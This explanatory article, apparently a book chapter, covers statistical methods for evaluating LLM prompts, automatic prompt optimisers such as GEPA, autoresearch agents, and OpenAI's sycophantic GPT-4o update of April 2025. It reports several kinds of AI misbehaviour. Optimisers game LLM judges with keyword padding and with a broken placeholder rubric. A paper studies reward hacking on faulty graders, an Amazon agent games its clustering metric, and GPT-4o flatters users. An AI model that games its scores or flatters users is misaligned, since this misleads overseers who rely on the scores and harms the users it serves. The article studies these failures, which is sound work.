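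Commey ran Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, open-weight models from 2024 with eight and seven billion parameters, on a Mac mini. Each model did three tasks, with 30 cases per task:

- Data extraction: find the details in a text such as an invoice or a support ticket and return them as JSON.
- Document answering: answer a question from supplied passages and cite them.
- Instruction following: keep to a stated format or length, or refuse a request that the rules forbid.

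Code graded the replies, and a case passed only if its reply passed every check. Commey compared a baseline prompt with four others. One added a short line about following instructions, another appended generic rules to the user's message, a third used a full set of improved instructions, and the last gave general guidance that also told the model to respect the task's own format and sources. Commey calls this an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes components to see what each contributes.

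| Passes out of 30 | Baseline | Short line | Generic rules | Full instructions | Guidance that respects the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

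With the generic rules, Qwen 2.5 went from 4 to 22 passes on extraction and from 26 to 9 on document answering. Its total over the three tasks fell only from 50 to 48 out of 90, which hid both changes.

### How uncertain a single score is

The formula for a 95% confidence interval in Yan's later post breaks down for some of these counts. For Llama 3's 0 out of 30 it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 30 failures proved that the model could never succeed. Commey uses the Wilson interval instead. For a pass rate p on n cases, with z = 1.96, it runs between

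[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 0 out of 30, this gives a range of 0% to 11%. For Qwen 2.5's document answering, it gives 70% to 95% with the baseline and 17% to 48% with the generic rules.

The bootstrap, another popular method, recalculates the score on many random resamples of the same cases. It has the same problem with 0 out of 30, because every resample of 30 failures also scores zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated evals with fewer than 100 cases and advises against bootstrap intervals for them.

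Separate intervals for each score are a poor way to compare versions because they ignore which cases changed. Suppose the appliance shop's assistant passes 20 of 30 cases with the old prompt and 26 with the new one. The intervals overlap (49% to 81% and 70% to 95%), but if the new prompt fixed six cases and broke none, the evidence for an improvement is stronger than the overlap suggests.

### Counting the cases whose verdict changed

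Both versions answered the same questions, so the team can compare them case by case. Cases that both versions pass, or both fail, do not help to tell the versions apart. McNemar's test therefore uses only the cases whose verdict changed. Let b be the number that the new version broke and c the number that it fixed. If the versions are equally good, each changed case is as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The exact form of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1, calculates how often b + c fair coins would land at least as unevenly as the observed split:

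p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summing over i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

The result is capped at 1 when b and c are equal. This p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither version is better, not the probability that the versions are equally good. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

The shop's shorter prompt raised the score from 170 to 176 out of 200 by fixing 15 cases and breaking 9. That gives p = 0.31, so chance could easily explain the gain. If the prompt had fixed six cases and broken none, the total would still have been 176, but p would have been 0.03. The team can't run this test from the two totals alone, which is one reason for the harness to store the verdict on every case.

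Commey's table gives only totals, but these limit how many cases each prompt change could have fixed or broken. Qwen 2.5 failed 4 document questions with the baseline prompt, so the generic rules can have fixed at most 4. They broke 17 if they fixed none (p = 0.000015) and 21 if they fixed all 4 (p = 0.0009), so the fall from 26 passes to 9 is statistically significant however many they fixed. Llama 3 passed no extraction cases with the baseline prompt, so the full instructions could not have broken any. They fixed 28, and the chance of 28 coin flips all landing the same way is less than one in 100 million.

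Commey also writes that Llama 3 "dropped" from 19 to 16 on document answering under the full instructions. The evidence for a drop is strongest if the instructions broke three cases and fixed none. Even then, p would be 0.25, the chance that three coin flips all land the same way, and it would be higher if the instructions fixed any cases. The rise from 19 to 22 with the generic rules is just as weak, so the experiment gives hardly any evidence that those rules helped Llama 3's document answering, though it gives good evidence that they hurt Qwen 2.5's.

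The rules may still have affected Llama 3. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of methods for reducing bias in LLM judges, recommends reading such results as "no evidence of effect" at the given sample size. Thirty cases can reveal only large effects. Even if every changed verdict goes the same way, at least six verdicts must change for p to fall below 0.05. Detecting small effects takes far more cases, as the later example of Claude Code shows.

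Testing whether the two models respond differently requires comparing their changes directly, not just noting that one result is significant and the other isn't. Qwen 2.5 lost 17 passes and Llama 3 gained 3, a gap of 20. If the two models' verdicts are independent, the standard error of that gap is about 6 even with the least favourable pairing, so the models probably do respond differently to the same rules.

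The 0.05 threshold is a convention, and results near it depend on which version of the test is used. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models on a public leaderboard that were 0.46 percentage points apart on 10,042 questions. A common approximation to McNemar's test gave p = 0.049, and the exact test gave p = 0.054. A difference this small between p-values should not determine whether a team releases a prompt.

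A confidence interval for the difference is more informative, because it also shows how large the effect might be. For pass-or-fail scores, the difference is (c − b)/n, and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

The shop's gain is 3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +7.8. If the team had ignored the fact that both versions answered the same questions, the interval would have been −3.7 to +9.7. Without pairing, it would have needed about twice as many cases to get the narrower interval. On 40 real pairs of models, Kotawala found that an unpaired comparison needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" because the team has already run both versions on the same questions.

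### Testing many prompts at once

Commey compared four prompts with the baseline on three tasks with each of two models, for a total of 24 comparisons. If no prompt had any effect, and each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The threshold here becomes 0.05/24, or about 0.002. Qwen 2.5's fall from 26 to 9 still passes, because its p-value is at most 0.0009. Five other results also pass however the cases pair up. All five are gains in extraction, including Qwen 2.5's rise from 4 to 22 under the same generic rules. Both results behind Commey's main finding, that one set of advice can help one task and harm another, therefore survive the correction.

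Qwen 2.5's fall from 26 to 16 under the full instructions is less certain. Its p-value lies between 0.002 and 0.03, so it meets the corrected threshold only if the instructions fixed no failures. In the other 17 comparisons, the total either stayed the same or changed too little to be significant even at the 0.05 level.

The Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) applies to comparisons of systems on an advertising benchmark, is less strict than Bonferroni but gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Commey's comparisons share the same cases, and Arawjo points out that Bonferroni can be needlessly strict when comparisons do.

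The shop can avoid much of this by naming its main comparison in advance. If it changes the prompt to improve replies about returns, it can test that effect at the 0.05 level and treat a surprising result on warranty questions as a reason to collect more of them. The team still needs a correction if it tries 24 prompts and reports the best one. Software that searches for prompts automatically makes this problem much worse.

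### Why 30 similar cases are not 30 separate pieces of evidence

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent, but Commey's are not. The document-answering set has 15 questions written by hand and 15 that a program generated from templates. A template for the shop might be "What does it cost to return a ___?", filled in with "blender", "kettle" and "toaster". If the assistant doesn't cite the policy for the blender, it probably won't for the kettle either, so the second failure adds little evidence.

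In a pessimistic case, each template question repeats one of the handwritten questions and always gets the same verdict. That would leave only 15 independent cases, and Qwen 2.5 would fall from roughly 13 passes to 5. The p-value would be between 0.008 and 0.04, which still suggests harm but would no longer be significant after correction for 24 comparisons. The actual template questions probably overlap less, since identical pairs could not produce an odd number of passes such as 9.

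Survey researchers have a rule of thumb for this. If each template produces m cases, and ρ is the correlation between the results of cases from the same template, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 200 questions from 40 templates with five questions each and a correlation of 0.5, that is 200/3, or about 67.

The loss can be large. Miller examined DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, as if the test had a ninth as many questions. Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten of a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with over 12,000 questions. Four of the nine gaps were too small for the test to detect reliably, or six after allowing for similarities within each subject.

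Templates are still useful for checking whether a prompt works with every product name or date format. But when the shop calculates its uncertainty, it should group the cases by template. It can simply average the change in score within each template, then test whether those averages tend to be positive or negative.

### Repeating a case and adding a new one

Running each case several times can also provide more data, but on Commey's machine, five runs of 30 cases would have produced 150 verdicts with no more information than the first 30. The published counts come from one run per case at temperature 0. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 50 handwritten cases and four prompts, Commey ran every case five times and got identical outputs each time. A single computer handling one request at a time can be that consistent.

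When replies do vary, repetition helps up to a point. Miller splits the uncertainty of an average score into two parts. Let V be the variance in success rates between questions, W the average variance between runs of the same question, n the number of questions and K the number of runs of each. The variance of the average score is then

(V + W/K) / n

Running each question more times shrinks only the second part of the variance, while adding questions shrinks both parts. In Miller's example, success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Running every question twice lowers the variance by a third, but using the same number of calls for twice as many questions halves it. Repeats alone can't lower it by more than two-thirds.

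Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to make scores steadier. In the same example, suppose the questions are true or false and a temperature of 0 turns each success rate above 50% into 100% and the rest into 0%. Runs no longer differ, but V triples to 1/4, which was the total variance of a single run before the change. The team gains no precision and can no longer gain any by repeating runs. It may also be testing a setting that its customers never use. If the shop's assistant runs at a temperature of 0.7, the eval should too.

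Measuring reliability requires running each question several times, because a single run can give the same score to assistants that fail in different ways. Anthropic calculates that an assistant with a 75% success rate succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time, assuming every run has the same 75% chance of success. An assistant that always answers three-quarters of the questions correctly and always fails the rest also scores 75%, but it succeeds three times in a row on 75% of the questions. Improving this second assistant means fixing its failures on particular questions, whereas the first needs to become more consistent.

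*Prompting Science Report 1*, a Wharton School study by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), shows how big the gap can be. The researchers asked GPT-4o 198 difficult science questions 100 times each, at temperature 0. With the standard prompt, it was right most of the time on about 47% of the questions, but right all 100 times on only about 30%.

### A strict grader and a weak baseline

The largest gain in Commey's table, Llama 3's rise from 0 to 28 on extraction, depends heavily on how the grader worked. In the earlier version, Llama 3 passed all 20 handwritten extraction cases with the baseline prompt and 18 with the improved prompt, which therefore seemed slightly harmful. The later test set includes those 20 cases, yet Llama 3 passed none of them with the baseline prompt.

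The earlier grader could extract JSON from surrounding text, while the later one required the entire reply to be valid JSON. Llama 3's baseline replies often put the JSON inside a Markdown code block or added an explanation. Other details may have changed too, but the stricter grading probably explains most of the reversal.

Commey therefore concludes that the minimal prompt was inadequate for strict JSON, not that general instructions are better. The right grader depends on the software that receives the reply. If the shop's software can strip the code block formatting, Llama 3's replies were already usable, and the new instructions are unnecessary because one line of code solves the same problem.

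The document-answering grader was also limited. It looked for citation markers and expected words, so a correct reply without a marker failed. The generic rules lowered the share of individual checks that Qwen 2.5 passed from 91% to 51%, but that doesn't show how many of its answers were wrong. The test also doesn't show which rule did the harm, because Commey added them all at once. To find out, a team would read the failed replies, then remove one rule at a time.

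If rules interact, removing them one at a time can miss the cause. A factorial experiment tests every combination. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) tests 27 combinations of instructions about format, persona and urgency on 164 programming problems with five models, for a total of 22,140 runs. Three rules that are each either present or absent make only eight prompts, few enough for the shop to test.

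Commey wrote the tasks, prompts and checks alone, and acknowledges that this could introduce bias and that a better baseline might shrink or reverse some of the differences. Commey also predicted only that the effects would vary by task, which almost any uneven results would confirm. The models were small even for 2024 and ran in compressed form. The experiment shows that sensible-looking advice can do serious harm, but not how often it does so with the models that companies now use.

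### Does the advice work on stronger models?

Meincke and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are more capable than Commey's models but are also old now. They began the same questions with either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". On some questions, GPT-4o's success rate differed by more than 60 percentage points between the two wordings, in one direction or the other. These differences are too large to be chance, even among 198 comparisons. But they largely cancelled out, so the overall scores were about the same.

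The shop could see this pattern if it judged a new phrase by one or two memorable questions. One developer would find that politeness helps, another would find that it hurts, and both could repeat their result. The full test set would show that neither phrasing is better overall.

Removing the instruction on how to format the answer had a clearer effect, but only on one measure. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points, while the share it got right more than half the time barely changed. The instruction seems to have made the model more consistent without enabling it to answer more questions, so whether it is worth keeping depends on how much the product needs that consistency.

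Newer models may also need less detailed advice. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a prompt with strict rules for reasoning had a four-point advantage on GPT-4o. On GPT-5 it scored 97 out of 100, the same as no special prompt, while a simpler request for step-by-step reasoning scored 99. With 100 problems, both the four-point and two-point gaps could easily be chance. GPT-5 could also improve by only three points over its score with no special prompt, so the test is weak evidence of whether the advice would help with harder work.

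Prompts tuned for one model sometimes help another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) took the best chess prompt for each of seven models and gave it unchanged to other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. A prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%. McNemar's test, which treats each rise or fall as a coin toss, gives p of about 0.04. But the 49 results come from only seven prompts, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than that p-value implies.

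*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found less benefit from exchanging tuned prompts among 11 models on a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another. In tests of 400 examples each, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, and most exchanges made no difference or did harm. One plausible reason for the contrast is that the chess prompts contained advice useful to any player, while the others mainly corrected one model's habits.

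The shop's prompt probably contains both kinds of instruction. The return policy applies whichever model the shop uses, but "do not apologise more than once" may be there only because the old model apologised too much. Before changing models, the team can run the same test cases on the new one with the full prompt and with a version that leaves out such corrections.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the fixed procedure that Tursio, a software company, follows when it changes models. Tursio runs a set of test tasks on the new model and rewrites the prompts that fail until all the tasks pass. It then runs a separate set of regression tests and adds to the first set if any of them fail. The regression tests are essential because Tursio has rewritten its prompts to pass the first set. Tursio's first model change took a couple of months, and the company reports that the procedure cuts this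 to a couple of weeks.

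## Automatic prompt search: when software runs the experiments

Software can now do the repetitive work of rewriting a prompt until it passes the tests. One example is GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a prompt optimiser that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues presented in *GEPA* (2025). It can try far more prompts than a person would, which makes it more likely to find a better one but also to pick one that only looks better.

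### How GEPA works

The team gives GEPA a starting prompt, a grader, a collection of cases and a limit on the number of runs. GEPA divides the cases into a feedback set and a validation set, then repeats these steps:

1. It chooses a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
2. It runs that prompt on a few feedback cases, three in the published experiments. It collects the traces, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as a list of documents that the search missed.
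3. A language model reads all this, diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three cases and discards it unless the score improves.
5. If the prompt survives, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

If step 1 always chose the prompt with the best average, the search would tend to get stuck on one idea. GEPA finds the prompts that scored highest on each validation case. It drops a prompt if another scored at least as well on every case and better on at least one, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that scored highest on more cases. If only one of the appliance shop's prompts handled exchanges correctly, it would stay in the pool despite a poor average, and later prompts could build on it. On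 four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always developing the best prompt.

One task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The starting prompt for the second search contained little more than an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version included instructions to look for what was still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

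### Results and replications

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with three other prompt optimisers (MIPROv2, TextGrad and Trace) and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model itself. They used six tasks: HotpotQA, two sets of maths problems, checking claims against Wikipedia, following precise instructions, and getting help from an outside model without revealing personal details.

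| Average test score | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| Trace | – | 56.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, about a sixth as many on average. The paper's headline claim of "up to 35x fewer" runs counts only the 678 runs that GEPA needed to find its best prompt on one task, although that search continued to 3,593. The six GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 in total.

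Some of the individual gains are less certain than the averages. One maths test had only 30 questions, each asked five times, so GPT-4.1 Mini's rise from 49% to 59% amounts to three questions. On the same test with Qwen3 8B, GRPO did better than GEPA.

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models that reason before answering. It also tested SkillOpt, which edits a page of instructions and keeps an edit only if it raises the validation score. The table shows the change in score, in points, from a one-line starting prompt, first on validation cases and then on held-out cases.

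| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GEPA | +1.3, then −0.6 | 0, then 0 |
| HotpotQA, SkillOpt | +0.8, then −6.2 | +15.6, then −3.2 |
| Maths, GEPA | +6.0, then +5.6 | +5.1, then +7.6 |
| Maths, SkillOpt | +6.0, then +0.4 | +6.0, then +3.6 |

GEPA's validation scores also include format and reliability, so the sizes of its two changes are only roughly comparable. GEPA's held-out gains in maths and SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA remain statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons.

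GEPA had raised GPT-4.1 Mini's HotpotQA score by 31 points, but it did not help either of these models. Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search for documents, whereas Giummarra and colleagues supplied the relevant paragraphs, which left less room for a better prompt to improve the results. A handwritten prompt also did worse than the single line.

Giummarra and colleagues then read every DeepSeek maths answer whose verdict changed. GEPA's prompt had fixed 18 and broken 4. In 12 of the 18, the model had run out of room before giving an answer. In the other six, its answer had been right but in a form that the grader rejected. None of the 18 showed that the model had become better at mathematics. The 12 completed answers are still an improvement for a user, but repairing the grader could have fixed the other six.

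### Why the best of many prompts looks better than it is

Suppose the shop has 20 equally good prompts, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and scores each one on its own random sample of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points. By chance, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. On fresh questions that prompt would average 80% again, so the team's apparent gain of seven points would not be real.

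In practice, the shop would use the same 100 questions for every prompt. If those questions happened to be easy, all 20 scores would rise together, which would not help any one prompt to win. If any two prompts differ on 8 of the 100 questions, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.75, and the best score averages roughly

80 + 7.5 × √(1 − 0.75) ≈ 84%

A shared test set therefore reduces this selection bias, but it makes the remaining bias harder to notice, because rerunning the winner on the same questions will mostly reproduce its lucky verdicts. An optimiser also builds new prompts from earlier winners, so it can keep adapting to the quirks of those 100 questions.

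Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the apparent gain when a search keeps the best of k candidates and none is truly better than the starting prompt:

gain ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

n is the number of validation cases, and σ is the standard deviation, across cases, of a candidate's score minus the starting prompt's. The formula tends to overestimate, so they also simulated the searches. For SkillOpt on maths with DeepSeek, the best of 20 worthless candidates typically gained 6.2 points on 50 cases. The real search gained 6.0, nearly all of which disappeared on held-out problems. GEPA's validation gain was also 6.0, but it had tried only three candidates on 100 cases, and in that simulation chance produced a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time. GEPA's gain persisted on held-out problems.

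The same bias can make a team regret a good choice. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) re-examined 12 optimiser runs for toxic-text detection and scored the rejected prompts on 1,000 test examples. The best rejected prompt seemed to beat the chosen one by 2.1 points, but the advantage was −0.1 points after correcting for having picked the best of many.

Trying many prompts does help. In one experiment in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), choosing among five new prompts at each step worked significantly better than accepting every new prompt unchecked, but checking a single new prompt before accepting it did not. The extra chances to find a good prompt seem to have mattered more than the protection against bad ones.

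### Development, validation and held-out sets

A team can get an honest estimate by dividing its cases into three, as machine-learning teams have long done. If the shop has 400 labelled questions, it might use them like this:

- Development set, 100 questions: the optimiser reads these traces and learns from the failures.
- Validation set, 150 questions: the scores decide which prompt wins.
- Held-out set, 150 questions: the team runs the old prompt and the winner on these once, at the end.

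If the team adjusts the prompt after seeing the held-out result, those 150 questions become validation questions, and the team needs new ones for the final check. All questions from one template should go in the same part, so that the held-out set contains no near-copies of questions the optimiser has read.

The final check often shows a smaller gain. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed 17 edited prompts and found an average improvement of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases. Of the 12 prompts that improved on validation, three got worse on the test. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each passed 16 of 24 development cases, but their scores differed by more than eight points on 120 held-out cases.

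Other searches lost little when tested on new data. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used GEPA with only 24 validation tasks, then tested the result on 500 tasks about other topics. The score rose from 0.70 to 0.78, a clear gain, though smaller than on validation. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), an automatic search used 150 clinical notes, and its results on another 150 were nearly the same. However, that study measured how closely the outputs of different prompts matched, and matching outputs can still be wrong.

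Even a clean held-out set only covers questions like those in it. *TextReg* (2026) warns that optimised prompts can grow longer and collect narrow rules, which may hurt performance on related but different tasks. Agrawal and colleagues' instruction-following test used kinds of instruction absent from the validation set, and a variant of GEPA that merges prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9% to 28.2%. To check for this problem, the shop could leave a product range out of the search and test the optimised prompt on a few questions about it.

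### Using a held-out set more than once

Few teams will collect 150 new questions for every release. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to reuse the old ones. The analyst can consult the held-out set only through a program, which compares a prompt's score on the development cases with its score on the held-out cases. If the two scores are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, the prompt has overfitted, and the program returns the held-out score with random noise added.

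The answers reveal so little about the held-out cases that the analyst cannot easily tune a prompt to them. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the number of cases, n, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this cap on overfitting as the method's main limit. An optimiser that keeps overfitting would reach the cap. The guarantee also assumes that the cases are drawn independently from one unchanging source, and it does not mean that 100 cases will stay reliable through 10,000 checks.

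A simpler precaution is to hide the details of the held-out cases from the optimiser. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes optimisers that ran for months on contract review and code assessment. They had access only to the training cases, and the harness recorded a single overall score for the held-out ones. On the largest set of cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers these results good evidence that the improvement was general.

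### Exploiting a faulty grader

A prompt can also score well because of a flaw in the grader. One of Wahi's agents explained the problems it found in legal clauses, and an LLM judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge favoured certain keywords. The optimiser exploited this by adding an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding problems.

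Fresh cases would help show whether a prompt had won by luck, but this prompt would have scored well on them too, because the same judge would still give higher scores for the same keywords. The team needs a different grader, such as a person who compares old and new explanations without knowing which is which.

Someone should also read the winning prompt. In another of Wahi's searches, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving scores, so the harness filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. These 3s were closer to the human scores than the judge's real verdicts had been, so the search selected the broken prompt as the best.

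In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested how much people can learn from reading the prompt. They ran GEPA with deliberately faulty graders. One rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI and for answering everyone else sensibly. Scores rose while real quality generally fell. Prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described the cheating method in plain words. Removing those instructions reduced the cheating and improved real quality.

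Detection was easier under these conditions than it would be in a product. Most of the searches were explicitly set up to find ways to exploit the grader, and the model that cleaned up the prompts was looking for a known trick. A few prompts also led to cheating that they didn't mention. Wahi adds a test case that no honest answer can pass, so detection doesn't depend on recognising the trick. If a system gets 100%, the team knows to look for a leak or a fault.

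### Agents that run whole series of experiments

In February 2026, the *GEPA* team announced a version that optimises other kinds of text. A month later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project drew attention to a similar loop for programs. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) describes the autoresearch protocol, in which a coding agent builds a first model, then tests one change at a time and keeps those that improve the validation score. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy believes agents can improve "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate".

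Such agents can work without supervision. The instructions in *EnvOpt* (2026) tell an agent that nobody is watching, that it must not stop after one improvement, and that it should finish with a report on what helped and what didn't.

Amazon used this method for twelve weeks on two systems behind its book recommendations. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 220 experiments. One system predicts a customer's next purchase, and the share of purchases among its top six suggestions rose from 3.79% to about 6.9%. Without being told to, the agent also designed a method for books that had only a text description, which let the system cover 5.8 times as many books.

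The first figure compares the agent's result with four weeks of an engineer's work, so it does not show what engineers would have achieved with the same computing budget. The agents also wasted many experiments. One tested the same unsuccessful training length at least six times, although its instructions said not to. In another run, eleven experiments in a row failed because the evaluation timed out, until a person stepped in.

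Agents running side by side can also see each other's work. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared code repository, so the two runs were no longer independent. The study also shows the value of writing down predictions. The researchers predicted in writing that one agent's solution would fail on new data, but its core method transferred best.

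### What people still have to decide

GEPA and its successors automate much of Yan's cycle, but they don't normally test the suggested cause of a failure on its own. For example, GEPA's diagnosis may be that a model needs better mathematical advice. It may then add that advice along with a formatting rule, and keep both because the formatting rule raised the score. An agent could separate search failures from reading failures by running the experiment with hand-picked passages, but someone has to ask it to explain the failures as well as raise the score.

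Choosing the score is harder to automate. Amazon's second system grouped books, and its main measure was how similar the books in each group were. The agent raised this measure by shrinking the groups until many contained a single book and were useless for browsing. People then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs, the agent never met all three of the team's targets at once. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the targets conflicted and that the agent had no way of asking whether they were the right ones.

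The shop could make the same mistake by telling an optimiser to reduce the share of conversations that reach a colleague. A prompt that never offers a handover would score well, but a customer burnt by a kettle would get another link to the manual instead of reaching a colleague. The team could add a test for injuries, but it would still have to decide whether the assistant should mention the return deadline to a customer who is unsure about keeping a blender. Mentioning the deadline helps the customer, while leaving it out saves the shop a refund, and an optimiser can find a prompt for either policy.

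## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: good test results and a bad release

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The new version had done well in offline tests and in an A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it despite some testers' misgivings.

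OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the update's effects included validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as flattery.

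### What OpenAI had checked

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide | No warning reported |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
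| Small A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it.

New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that engineers had made many candidate versions of the update, and that a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores went into A/B tests. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

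The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal testing. But if the team had already identified the problem, OpenAI could have written a test for it before the release.

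### What an A/B test can show

Suppose the appliance shop runs an A/B test, giving 2,000 randomly chosen customers its old prompt and another 2,000 its new one, and counts how many go on to contact a human agent. With the old prompt 15% do, and with the new one 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

p_B − p_A ± 1.96 √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

or −3 points, give or take 2.1. Because the shop assigned customers at random, the new prompt probably caused the drop.

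The test doesn't show whether the drop is an improvement, since a prompt that never offered a colleague would also cause a drop. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the team still has to choose a worthwhile outcome to measure.

It also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If each update is slightly more flattering than the last and users slightly prefer it, every update can win its A/B test while the product gets steadily worse.

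A short test can't show effects that take months to appear, and a small one will miss rare harms. After it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a group of 10,000, that is seven people. If a new version raised the rate by half, there would be ten or eleven, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, OpenAI would need about 110,000 users in each group and a way of recognising the signs.

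### Why thumbs-up ratings were a poor measure

The public complaints do not prove that the A/B test was wrong, because they came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the average user may still have preferred HH. But the test could not show whether people were better off with the version they preferred.

The shop could run into the same problem. Suppose one version of its assistant tells customers about the 10% return fee and another leaves it out. In an A/B test with 1,000 customers per version, 30% give the first version a thumbs-up and 50% the second. A week later, the refunds arrive with the fee deducted, and customers who used the second version are angrier, but they rated the assistant before they learned about the fee.

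The shop can't fix this by testing more customers. With 1,000 per version, the 20-point advantage has a margin of about 4 points. With 100,000 the margin is 0.4, and the shop is even more confident in the wrong version. If the team uses the effect on ratings to estimate the effect on customers' welfare, measured on the same scale, then

expected squared error = (effect on ratings − effect on welfare)² + sampling variance

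More data shrinks only the second term. The first term is a failure of what social scientists call construct validity, meaning that the measure does not track what the team wants to know. Internal validity, which random assignment helps secure, concerns whether the change caused the measured difference.

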